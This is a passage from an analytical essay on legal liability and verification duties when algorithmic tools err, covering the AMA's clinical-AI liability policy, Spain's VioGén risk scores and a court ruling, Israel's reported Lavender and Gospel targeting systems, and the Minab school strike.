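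The American Medical Association (AMA) has tried to move some of this liability away from doctors. On 29 October 2026 it published a framework on who should answer for failures of clinical AI, as Muoio (2026) reported in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*. The framework gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the association argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over its development and deployment. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the framework targets suppliers' indemnification clauses.

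The AMA's guiding principle is that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm should be accountable. In the Alabama case, this would probably have meant shared responsibility. HeartWise was best placed to know which age group its programme suited and to tell the clinic. The clinic decided whom to screen, and the doctors were best placed to act on Sampson's family history.

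The AMA's November policy goes further by calling for federal and state laws to shield doctors who used an AI product as intended. Bettelheim reports that the association wants injured patients to seek compensation from manufacturers and suppliers instead of suing physicians for malpractice. A hospital, insurer or supplier that makes a product mandatory would be liable for the product's harmful errors. This seems fair for hospitals, since a doctor who cannot choose another tool depends on the hospital to have tested the required one.

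The policy would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Without insurance, a patient might lose her claim against the doctor and win one against a start-up that cannot pay. Disclosure would restore some of the information that hospitals will lose when the federal model cards disappear. An earlier AMA policy called for explanations of each output as well as data on safety and efficacy. The data would probably protect patients more than the explanations, because heat maps and stated reasons reveal errors poorly.

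Hospitals and device makers have stated their positions mainly in the debate over FDA regulation, not in reply to the AMA. Hospitals generally want developers and suppliers to monitor AI systems' performance, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to identify. But a hospital can count missed cases in its own records without looking inside the model, so this is a weak reason for it to do no monitoring. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If both groups got their way, hospitals would leave monitoring to developers, who might do little of it for products they considered low-risk.

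### Whether a shield would make doctors less careful

The AMA's shield may give doctors less reason to check AI output, because nobody could sue them for following it. Doctors already miss many AI errors even though they are legally responsible for their decisions. Medical Economics quoted a speaker at an AMA panel who said that physicians using AI "should understand they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", which is hard to reconcile with the November policy.

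Supporters of a shield can answer that doctors also check because they care about their patients and their reputations, and that the threat of a lawsuit does no good when checking is impossible. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the doctor may be unable to verify what went into the system. The AMA has also said that worries about liability make doctors hesitate to adopt AI, which could deprive patients of tools that work.

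More seriously, the shield seems to protect a doctor only when she follows the software. A radiologist who acted on a false flag could say that the product caused the injury, but one who overruled a correct flag could not, and mock jurors judged that radiologist most harshly. Doctors would then have even more reason to agree with the AI when they think it is wrong. An AMA brief on state laws raises the question of liability for not using AI, so the association could extend its proposal to cover doctors who disagree with the AI.

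Lawmakers would also have to define "as intended". A developer could write in its terms that doctors must never rely on the output without confirming it. Any doctor who did so would then have used the product improperly and lost her protection. It would be safer to define intended use by the type of patient and the medical purpose. Under that definition, the shield might not have covered the doctors in *Sampson*, if Salloum was right about the programme's intended age group.

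A narrower shield could cover only errors that a doctor had no reasonable way to detect. Under it, the doctors would have been protected if HeartWise had applied the wrong range to Sampson's measurements and the clinic could not have known. They would still have been responsible for ignoring his age and family history. A federal anti-discrimination rule takes a similar approach. According to the AMA, which opposed the original proposal, the rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms.

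Protecting doctors from liability doesn't help when AI acts without a doctor. Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability, and that Doctronic, the company testing AI prescription renewals there, had bought malpractice insurance. He thinks more technology companies may accept part of the liability for partly autonomous systems. A clause like HeartWise's would hardly protect them if no doctor had reviewed the prescription.

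## Police risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police use software called VioGén to rate the risk that a man will again attack a current or former partner who has reported him. The interior ministry launched it in 2007, under a 2004 law on gender violence, and it covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The ministry runs both VioGén and the national police forces, so if relying on the software's ratings leads to a death, the victim's family can claim against the state without first dividing the blame between a developer and a user.

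### A score made of yes-or-no answers

When a woman reports an assault, an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, marking each as present or absent. The indicators include whether the man used a weapon, whether he has shown extreme jealousy and whether his threats have escalated in the past six months. The software adds up the weights of those that are present and converts the total into one of five levels. The table combines the thresholds of an earlier form, version 4.0, with later review periods and the spread of cases in 2021. All of this data comes from *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms.

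| Risk level | Total score | Next routine review | Share of active cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | up to 9.4 | – | 45.3% |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | within 60 days | 41.8% |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | within 30 days | 12.0% |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | within 7 days | 0.8% |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | within 72 hours | 0.02% |

Suppose a woman's answers add up to 21, which is low risk. If the officer then learns that the man has a psychiatric disorder, an indicator worth 3 points, her total rises to 24, which is medium risk.

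A woman's risk level determines how much protection the police give her. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation republished by The Star, reports that women with low scores mainly receive follow-up calls. At higher levels, police patrol near the woman's home and track the man's movements, and at the extreme level they guard her around the clock. Under the rules in force in 2016, a woman rated at negligible risk got the same information as anyone who reports a crime. Unless a court had ordered protection, the police had no deadline for reassessing her.

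The designers based the weights on how strongly each indicator was associated with a new attack in a study of 3,907 women who reported violence in late 2015, whom they followed until the end of April 2016. Experts then doubled the weights of most of the 13 indicators they considered signs of possible homicide, such as death threats and the woman's own belief that the man might kill her. Weighting the answers improved the AUC by only about two percentage points, so simply counting the "yes" answers would apparently have worked nearly as well.

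VioGén began as a statistical formula, not a neural network, and anyone with the weights could calculate a score by hand. Martínez, García and colleagues describe its forms as actuarial tools built with classical statistics. They say the main score estimates the risk of any new violence, however minor, including a breach of a court order. In 2019 the ministry added a separate scale for homicide risk.

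### Opacity that disclosure could cure

The formula was opaque to the women it rated because the ministry kept it secret. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit but never got access to the data. Some details became public, including the thresholds above, which one of the system's designers published in 2017. But a woman still could not see how the police had arrived at her own rating. Of 31 women Eticas interviewed, 35% had not been told their rating.

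Disclosure could remove this kind of opacity. If a woman's lawyer had the officer's answers and their weights, the lawyer could find a wrong "no" and show whether correcting it would have raised her risk level. Wrong answers seem common. More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, often because they had to answer it in shock, right after an attack. Eticas found these women through a survivors' network, so they may not be typical. A woman named Luz told the Times that police repeatedly rated her low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. Her rating rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer.

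To judge how well the formula works, independent researchers would need the scores and data on what later happened to the women. As with Epic's sepsis model, publishing the formula alone would not be enough.

The designers wanted the thresholds to miss few dangerous cases, but they also set them in proportion to the resources available for protection. Eticas goes too far in concluding that the system gives out only as many extreme ratings as police resources allow, since resources were one of three criteria. Still, a low rating means partly that other women need the patrols more. A judge deciding on a restraining order should know this, because the word "low" does not suggest it.

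Spanish officials told the Times that they were exploring AI that would draw on more sources and learn on its own. If they chose a complex model, publishing it would no longer be enough to let a lawyer check a rating.

### Officers who rarely change the score

Officers can raise the software's risk rating but cannot lower it. They accept the rating about 95% of the time, according to both a 2014 study that Eticas cites and officials who spoke to the Times a decade later.

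This figure alone does not show that officers are careless. The ministry says that 14% of women at low risk and 8% at negligible risk report being harmed again. An officer who left 100 low ratings unchanged would therefore see no further report from about 86 of the women. A better test would be whether women whose ratings officers raise are attacked more often than women with the same original score whose ratings they leave unchanged.

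There are signs of automation bias, though. Eticas cites a report that officers relied on the software more when the pandemic increased their workload, and a police union says that some officers each look after more than 100 victims. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested to the Times that people state their own decision before seeing the machine's. As with radiologists, this could make officers quicker to dismiss a correct warning, but the rule against lowering a rating would limit that danger.

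A 2015 Spanish law requires oversight, including audits, of fully automated decisions by public bodies. The rule doesn't cover VioGén because an officer formally confirms each rating. Eticas argues that VioGén is automated in practice because officers almost never change its output, as the 95% figure shows, and that it should face the same scrutiny.

### Women killed after low ratings

Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain. Police had assessed 247 of them with VioGén. The ministry would not release those women's ratings, but the Times found 98 of them in reports from a judicial agency.

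| | Negligible or low risk | Medium risk or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Active cases in 2024 | 83% | 17% |
| Killed women with known ratings | 55 (56%) | 43 (44%) |

The ratings appear to have some predictive value. More than half of the killed women had one of the two lowest ratings, but about 83% would have if the ratings carried no information. On these figures, a woman rated medium or higher was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman rated lower, despite getting more protection. The comparison is rough, because the killings span more than a decade and the 83% figure comes from a single year. The low-rated group accounts for most of the deaths because it is much larger, and its members get the least protection.

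Eticas had less data. It studied 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 after reporting violence, and counted 71 of them as missed by VioGén because they had no protection order. Judges grant those orders, so the lack of one does not show what VioGén had predicted. For the same reason, the data cannot support Eticas's claim that the system rates women without children lower. Of the women killed, 6 of the 21 without children had an order, compared with 48 of the 100 mothers. That difference could be due to chance, and it also reflects judges' decisions.

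The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also says that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, since about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who reported violence were later killed. A study of the homicide scale by the ministry's own researchers supports this. As Eticas summarises it, the scale had a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 19%. Those figures imply that about one in ten cases in the study ended in a killing. At the real rate, about 30 in 100,000 women would be killed. The scale would flag 25 of them and about 40,000 other women, so roughly one flag in 1,600 would precede a killing. Police cannot guard 40,000 women, but a flag can still prompt a judge to ask for an expert assessment, which is how the ministry uses it.

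The ministry's main defence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since VioGén began. But the law, the courts and much else also changed over those years, so the fall may not all be due to VioGén, and it would be unethical to leave some women unassessed for comparison. The data also have the same flaw as the pneumonia records. If police protect a woman rated high risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

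### A negligible rating and a killing a month later

On 17 September 2016, Stefany González Escarraman, aged 26, went to the Civil Guard in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville, and asked for protection from her husband. She had a bruised eye, a swollen cheekbone and scratches on her neck. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused a restraining order, citing that rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. A month later, her husband stabbed her to death in front of their two children.

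Her parents and children sued. On 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears claims against the central government, ordered the interior ministry to pay them €180,000 (The Local, *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family*, 2020). Magro Servet, a Supreme Court judge, quotes the ruling at length in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (2021).

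Spanish law made the claim easier than a negligence suit because the constitution entitles people to compensation for injuries that public services cause, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. A claimant must still prove causation, which the state had serious grounds to dispute because the judge had made the final decision and was not obliged to follow the police rating. For this reason, the Council of State, which advises the government, had recommended rejecting the claim and suggested that the family complain of judicial error instead.

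The court accepted that the rating did not bind the judge and that the officers had formally followed the protocol. But it held that the rating still determined what protection the police gave and provided the judge with specialist information about the danger. The officers had failed to recognise an existing risk, and recognising it could have prevented the murder.

The family had asked for about €376,000. The court awarded €70,000 to each child and €20,000 to each parent, partly because the police had caused the death only indirectly. It did not estimate the probability that better protection would have saved her. Some legal systems estimate that probability and award the same share of the damages for the lost chance of survival.

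### What the officers should have done

For the details of what went wrong, the court relied on a dissenting opinion from within the Council of State. According to the dissent, the officers should have done the following:

- They should have questioned neighbours and the husband's mother, who had seen the attack.
- They should have given weight to the medical report, since she had injuries and he had none.
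- They should have looked into her claim that he had tried to kill his first wife while he was a policeman in the Dominican Republic. A treaty allowed Spain to request his criminal record.
- They should have revised the rating when new evidence appeared. Five days after her complaint, he walked into a municipal office where staff were interviewing her, and she trembled and could hardly speak. The Civil Guard was in contact with that office but left the rating unchanged.

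The officers could have checked the formula's inputs and compared its output with the other evidence without understanding the formula, and they had the power to raise the risk level themselves. The court said that the police response had to go "beyond the collection of automated data" and called for specialised officers to reassess the danger. The result would probably have been the same if the police had used a neural network instead of the formula.

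The dissent's reasoning is weaker where it treats the killing as proof that the rating was wrong, because some women at negligible risk will be attacked even if officers make no mistakes. The evidence that the officers had or could have obtained before the killing is much more convincing.

The outcome is less clear if officers investigate thoroughly, enter every answer correctly and still get a negligible rating. Under the ruling, the state must pay even when a public service has functioned normally, which suggests that the family would win. But the ruling also exempts the state when someone else's act was decisive, and much of its reasoning concerns what these officers neglected. Strict liability of this kind means that a family does not have to prove a fault inside a secret system, but it gives officers little guidance on how much checking is enough.

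### The version that replaced it

The ministry put a new version, VioGén 2, into operation in October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025), and a new police protocol followed on 1 July 2025. The new model abolishes the negligible level (El Periódico de Ceuta, *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*), which removes the label that misled the judge in Sanlúcar la Mayor. Whether it protects women better depends on what police do for women now rated low risk, and police have more cases to handle. They were supervising 111,166 in September 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*), compared with about 69,000 five years earlier.

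*Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of the algorithms in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk. The national share was similarly low in 2021, at 0.85%. The regional government also pointed out that three of the last four women killed in the region had low ratings. If about four-fifths of all cases are rated low risk, even a useful score could easily produce that result, and four deaths are too few to judge it by. But the request suggests that a regional government responsible for helping victims cannot examine the formula itself.

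The same month, a specialist prosecutor called VioGén 2 a "good" tool. But *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that the units that are supposed to assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist. Without their assessments, a judge has less information to check the police score against.

On 1 December, the acting interior minister announced that the police assessment would gain new indicators, including digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad*, 2026). The ministry drew up the new risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, and the next government will have to introduce them (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026). To weight them properly, the ministry also needs to know how common they are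 in cases where nobody was killed. If economic control appears in most reported cases, it will do little to distinguish the most dangerous men from the rest.

Better indicators can help only women the police know about. Of the 47 women killed between January and late November 2026, 34 had no earlier report on record against their killer, according to AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026).

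## AI-generated target lists in Gaza and the duty to verify

Spanish police use VioGén to decide whom to protect, so its gravest error is to rate a dangerous man too low. Israel's military has used software to help find targets in Gaza, and such software is most dangerous when it marks a civilian as a militant. The law of war allows armies to use such software, but commanders must do what they practicably can to check that each target is lawful.

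### What an attacker must check

The main rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military and not civilian. Israel has not joined the treaty, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be customary law as well, which would bind Israel in wars against both states and armed groups.

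"Feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that an attacker must take a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or danger to troops. A commander who could get drone footage of a house by waiting ten minutes would normally have to wait, but perhaps not if men inside were firing rockets at a town.

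Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. This arguably covers how an army tests its software and trains the people who use it, long before any attack. Under Article 50, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the article does not specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that only substantial doubt counts. Since 2023, the US Defense Department's manual has directed commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

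Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him, but the tribunal found that he could honestly have concluded this from what he knew.

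The test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it should not excuse those who chose to remain poorly informed. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a war crimes prosecutor said that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" (quoted in Wolf). Courts use a similar idea in the hospital cases when they consider what a hospital should have known about its equipment.

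### How the duty differs from negligence

Both a reasonable doctor and a reasonable commander can be wrong without being at fault. But a doctor owes her duty to her patient, while a commander owes his to civilians, including the enemy's. Under the rule of proportionality, he may also knowingly cause civilian deaths if he does not expect them to be excessive compared with the military advantage. And he can break the duty to verify without harming any civilian, for example by bombing an unchecked house that turns out to be an arms depot. Nobody would have a negligence claim in that case, because negligence requires harm.

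The greatest difference is that injured civilians, unlike injured patients, usually can't sue. The Protocol makes states liable to pay compensation for violations, but mostly leaves other states to claim it, and courts generally grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do abroad. Israeli law exempts the state from liability for combat operations and since 2012 has largely barred claims by residents of Gaza. Criminal prosecution is rarely an alternative, because the International Criminal Court's statute covers intentional attacks on civilians, not careless verification. After most mistaken strikes, the only likely consequence is an internal military inquiry.

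In one exception, a district court in The Hague in 2022 held the Netherlands liable, at first instance, for bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007. The state had not adequately shown what information justified treating the compound as a military target. If other courts took this approach, an army that had kept only a software score would struggle to defend its decision to strike.

### What the public knows about Gospel and Lavender

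Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. Israel's military, the IDF (2024), describes it in a statement last updated in October 2026 as a tool that combines large data sets and points analysts to objects worth researching. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), an article by Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, reports that Israeli officials credited Gospel with increasing the number of targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day.

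Lavender reportedly does something similar for people. Most of what the public knows about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the system learned the characteristics of known members of the armed groups Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same features in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. These features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. The system gave each person a score, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a target came home.

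The Israeli military disputes much of this.

| Unnamed officers' account | Israeli military's account |
|---|---|
| Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and no AI system predicts who is a terrorist |
| It marked as many as 37,000 people | It is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack |
| About 10% of those it marked were errors | No error rate given, but the tools reduce errors |
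| An officer might spend 20 seconds on a target, mainly checking that it was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently, and an authorised officer must approve it |

Every claim in the left-hand column rests on anonymous sources. Fortune (2024) repeated the main figures but could not verify them. In the investigation, as quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools Israel uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but that does not confirm the 10% or 20-second figures.

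Both accounts may be partly true. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the IDF describes how its process is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF says what its directives require of analysts but not how long they spent on each target, which fits this reading.

Elliott also points to the pace of the bombing, citing the air force's announcement that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review targets, and doubts that they could have done so carefully. Ten lawyers would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is short but much longer than 20 seconds. Some targets also came from a list the military had prepared before the war. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI,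 describes a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts that built this "bank". In a reply to Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox added that not every target file needs a lawyer's review, and warned against relying on unnamed sources. So although the pace shows that the military was in a hurry, it doesn't show how carefully analysts checked each name.

### Where errors can enter

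Wolf uses the reported systems as an illustration, without assuming the reports are accurate. He divides targeting into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies at every one, because carelessness at any stage can cancel out care at the others. For example, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because planners had mistaken it for another building. They could have judged correctly which buildings were lawful targets and still hit the embassy.

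The table simplifies Wolf's scheme, and some of the examples are new.

| Stage | Question | Possible error | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which groups may the army attack? | The category includes civilians, such as clerks | Lawyers review the category |
| Classification | Does this person belong to one? | A civilian has habits in common with militants | Measure the error rate, raise the threshold, check other evidence |
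| Identification and location | Is this that person, and is he here? | A relative is carrying his phone | Confirm his identity and presence shortly before the attack |

Wolf finds no sign that Lavender was used for legal qualification. People apparently decided that members of Hamas's military wing were lawful targets, and the software was meant to find them. But the choice of training examples can make that category less clear. One officer told +972 Magazine that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers, because the people preparing it had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If so, the software could have marked civilians even when it worked exactly as designed.

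An army fighting regular soldiers can usually classify people by their uniforms. Against fighters without uniforms, it has to rely on weaker signs, none of which makes a person a lawful target. Changing phones, for example, is evidence of membership in a militant group only if militants do it much more often than other people, and that can change. Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes in the first week of the war, so frequent changes of address must have become a far weaker sign of membership. A system trained on peacetime data would not have accounted for this unless someone retrained it.

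Lowering the score threshold finds more militants but also marks more civilians. Wolf imagines a strict threshold that finds only half of the militants, but 99% of the people it marks are militants. If there were 10,000 militants, it would mark about 5,050 people, 50 of them civilians. Suppose a looser threshold marks 10,000 people, about 90% of them militants. It finds 4,000 more militants but also marks 950 more civilians. The average error rate is 10%, but nearly one in five of the added people is a civilian. An officer who knows only the average would underestimate the chance that someone just above the looser threshold is a civilian.

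Elliott reports that, according to the unnamed sources, Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, loosened Lavender's search parameters in the first weeks of the war. If that is true, the unit needed to measure Lavender's error rate again, as a hospital has to after changing the threshold of a sepsis alarm.

### A list of 1,000 names

Suppose a system marks 1,000 people as militants and is wrong about 100 of them. The officer reviewing the list sees only each person's name and score, so he cannot tell which 100 are wrong, however long he looks. If he rejects 100 names at random, about 90 of the remaining 900 will still be wrong.

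Checking that each person is a man can catch only women, so if four of the 100 civilians on the list are women, the check would miss the other 96. A better check would use evidence the software did not have, such as drone footage or a recent report from an informant. Suppose this identifies 70 of the 100 civilians but also leads the officer to reject 90 of the 900 real militants.

| Review | Names approved | Civilians among them | Error rate |
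|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Removing women | 996 | 96 | 9.6% |
| Independent evidence | 840 | 30 | 3.6% |

The better check spares 70 civilians, but its military disadvantage is that 90 militants also escape attack. Wolf's weighing exercise requires figures like these, so the first precaution at this stage is to measure the error rate.

According to +972 Magazine, Israeli army officers checked several hundred of Lavender's suggestions by hand about two weeks into the war, found 90% of them correct, and then received broad permission to adopt its lists. This was a form of local validation, which many American hospitals never carried out on their sepsis alarms. If the officers checked 300 names, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%. But the check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also employed civilians, so some of the people counted as correct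 may not have been lawful targets.

The IDF's rules leave some doubt about how independent its checks are. The IDF says that analysts examine a suggestion from Gospel in light of the sources behind it, and use additional information where relevant. An analyst who goes back to those sources can catch a mistranslated message or a confusion between two men with the same name, but she would need a different source to discover that an informant had lied.

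Even the figure of 100 civilians understates the possible harm. If "Where's Daddy?" were wrong about a man's presence one time in 20, 50 of 1,000 strikes would hit homes where the target was absent. Relatives and neighbours could also die in strikes on real militants. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) quotes an unnamed operator who said the rules allowed a strike on a Hamas fighter without special permission even if it was expected to kill 20 civilians. The IDF says it weighs the expected civilian harm separately for every strike.

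No treaty specifies whether a 90% chance that someone is a militant is enough to justify attacking him. Some commanders would call that a reasonable belief, but a one-in-ten chance of killing the wrong man is not a trivial doubt. The duty to verify makes the exact threshold less important, because the attacker must make any further feasible check that could remove much of the doubt, whatever the starting probability.

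Whether more checking was feasible depends partly on staffing. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. A team of 100 analysts on twelve-hour shifts would need about five days to spend ten minutes on each name, or about a month to spend an hour on each. An army with hundreds of analysts could probably have managed ten minutes per name even in a major war. Outsiders lack the information to judge how many drones and informants it could have spared to collect new evidence.

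### Whether a commander needs an explanation

Sullivan argues that commanders need explainable systems to follow the law. They have to decide honestly whether someone is taking part in the fighting, and they can't base that decision on facts they don't know. To verify a target, Sullivan argues, they also have to know what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it. Sullivan criticizes governments for moving away from explainability. NATO made it a principle of its first AI strategy but set no goals for it in the revised version, and a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI does not mention it.

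Kwik and Van Engers (2021) similarly argue in *Algorithmic fog of war* that AI that cannot be interpreted at all is inconsistent with the law of war, because an attacker must be able to foresee how it will behave. But they mainly discuss physical weapons such as robots, not software that advises an officer.

Others would rely on tested reliability and independent intelligence. Wolf's analysis supports this view. Wolf does not reject explanation, but considers it unlikely that an officer could retrace how a complex system combined so many features, especially in wartime. The officer can instead use the system's measured error rate and evidence the system has not used. Armies already rely on informants this way. A commander cannot see into an informant's mind, but can ask how often the informant has been right and whether anyone else has seen the same thing.

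This seems the better reading of Article 57, which requires an attacker to verify the target rather than the recommendation. If a drone shows a man loading a rocket launcher, the commander has a reason to attack that does not depend on the score. A list of the features that raised the man's score would add little, and could even mislead by making a weak inference sound like a fact, as explanations of X-ray classifiers can.

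Sullivan is still right that officers need some information about the system. Without knowing which data it used, they can't tell whether their own evidence is independent. An officer who confirms a suspicion with a phone record may not realise that the same record produced the score. A list of the system's inputs would prevent this mistake, and an army can provide one even for a model that nobody can explain.

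The case for explanation is strongest in judgements about proportionality. Whether a man belonged to Hamas has a correct answer, so researchers can in principle measure how often a system gets it right. They have no comparable way to check a judgement about whether ten expected deaths would be excessive. Sullivan notes that Germany considers abstract calculations of military advantage impossible. If software assessed proportionality, a commander could not look up its error rate or follow its reasoning, so he would have to make the judgement himself.

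Reliability is also hard to test in war. Armies often cannot find out whom a strike killed, and they may count any dead man as a militant. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. The organisation wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states put safeguards in place. Armies have to rely more on the independent check when nobody can measure a system's error rate.

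### Automation bias and speed

Such a check works only if officers are willing to disagree with the software. Most experiments on automation bias have involved doctors or other civilians, but a few have used military tasks. Dorsey cites a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in *International Studies Quarterly*, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI could therefore make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

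In another study, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, participants briefly saw images of people, classified them as enemies or civilians, and then chose whether to fire in a simulated drone strike. A robot gave random opinions. When it disagreed with the participants, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were not trained soldiers, and nobody's life was at stake, so neither experiment can show how often an intelligence officer would make the same mistake. But soldiers can make it too. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British jet near the border of Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

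Dorsey argues that speed makes such errors more likely. Software can produce a list so long that staff skip verifying some targets. An early estimate can also anchor a commander's judgement. If the software predicts five civilian deaths, he may stay close to that figure even after learning that a family has moved in next door. Dorsey fears that commanders who rarely make these assessments themselves will gradually lose the ability to do so.

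RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise suggests that the hurried reviews in the press reports, if they took place, probably resulted from automation bias, tiredness and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. But Israel's military said in a statement to the Washington Post, which NZ Herald also carried, that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. Software could do this if it gave analysts more time to examine each target, but it is less likely to if the army uses the time saved to attack more targets.

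Other armies want the same speed. Human Rights Watch reports that British forces presented Project ASGARD, a prototype they tested in Estonia in 2025, as a way to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. The organisation argues that an army cannot choose a method that leaves too little time for checks and then use the lack of time as an excuse. Woodcock and Dorsey returned to the subject in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), after an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran.

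The argument is persuasive where the attacker controls the timing. An army that waits for a man to come home before bombing his house can usually wait another day to confirm who he is. The argument is less persuasive for a commander under rocket fire, who has to act on what he knows.

Faster software also increases the number of people needed to check its output. If a proper check takes four hours, an army that finds 50 targets a year needs 200 hours of analysts' time annually. At 100 targets a day, it needs 400 hours every day, or about 34 analysts on twelve-hour shifts. A large intelligence service could easily supply that many, so an army that introduced the software without assigning them could hardly claim that checking was not feasible.

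## The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile that was almost certainly American hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American records still labelled the school building as an IRGC facility. This error was already in a database, whereas critics of Israel's Lavender software worry that the software itself will wrongly infer that a man is a militant. The dispute over Minab is about how far AI helped turn the error into an attack.

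### The attack and the death toll

Amnesty International reports that air strikes began across Iran at 9.45am and that, according to the provincial governor, the missile hit the school an hour later. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022 concluded that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

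Counts of the dead differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives figures from Minab's prosecutor and from independent investigators. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the UN mission's estimate of how many were children, and *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives Iranian state media's count. An article on the legal site Lawfare gives the highest figure.

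| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN mission | at least 156 | about 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |
| Just Security | at least 165 | no separate figure |
| Iranian state media | 168 | most |
| Lawfare | at least 175 | most |

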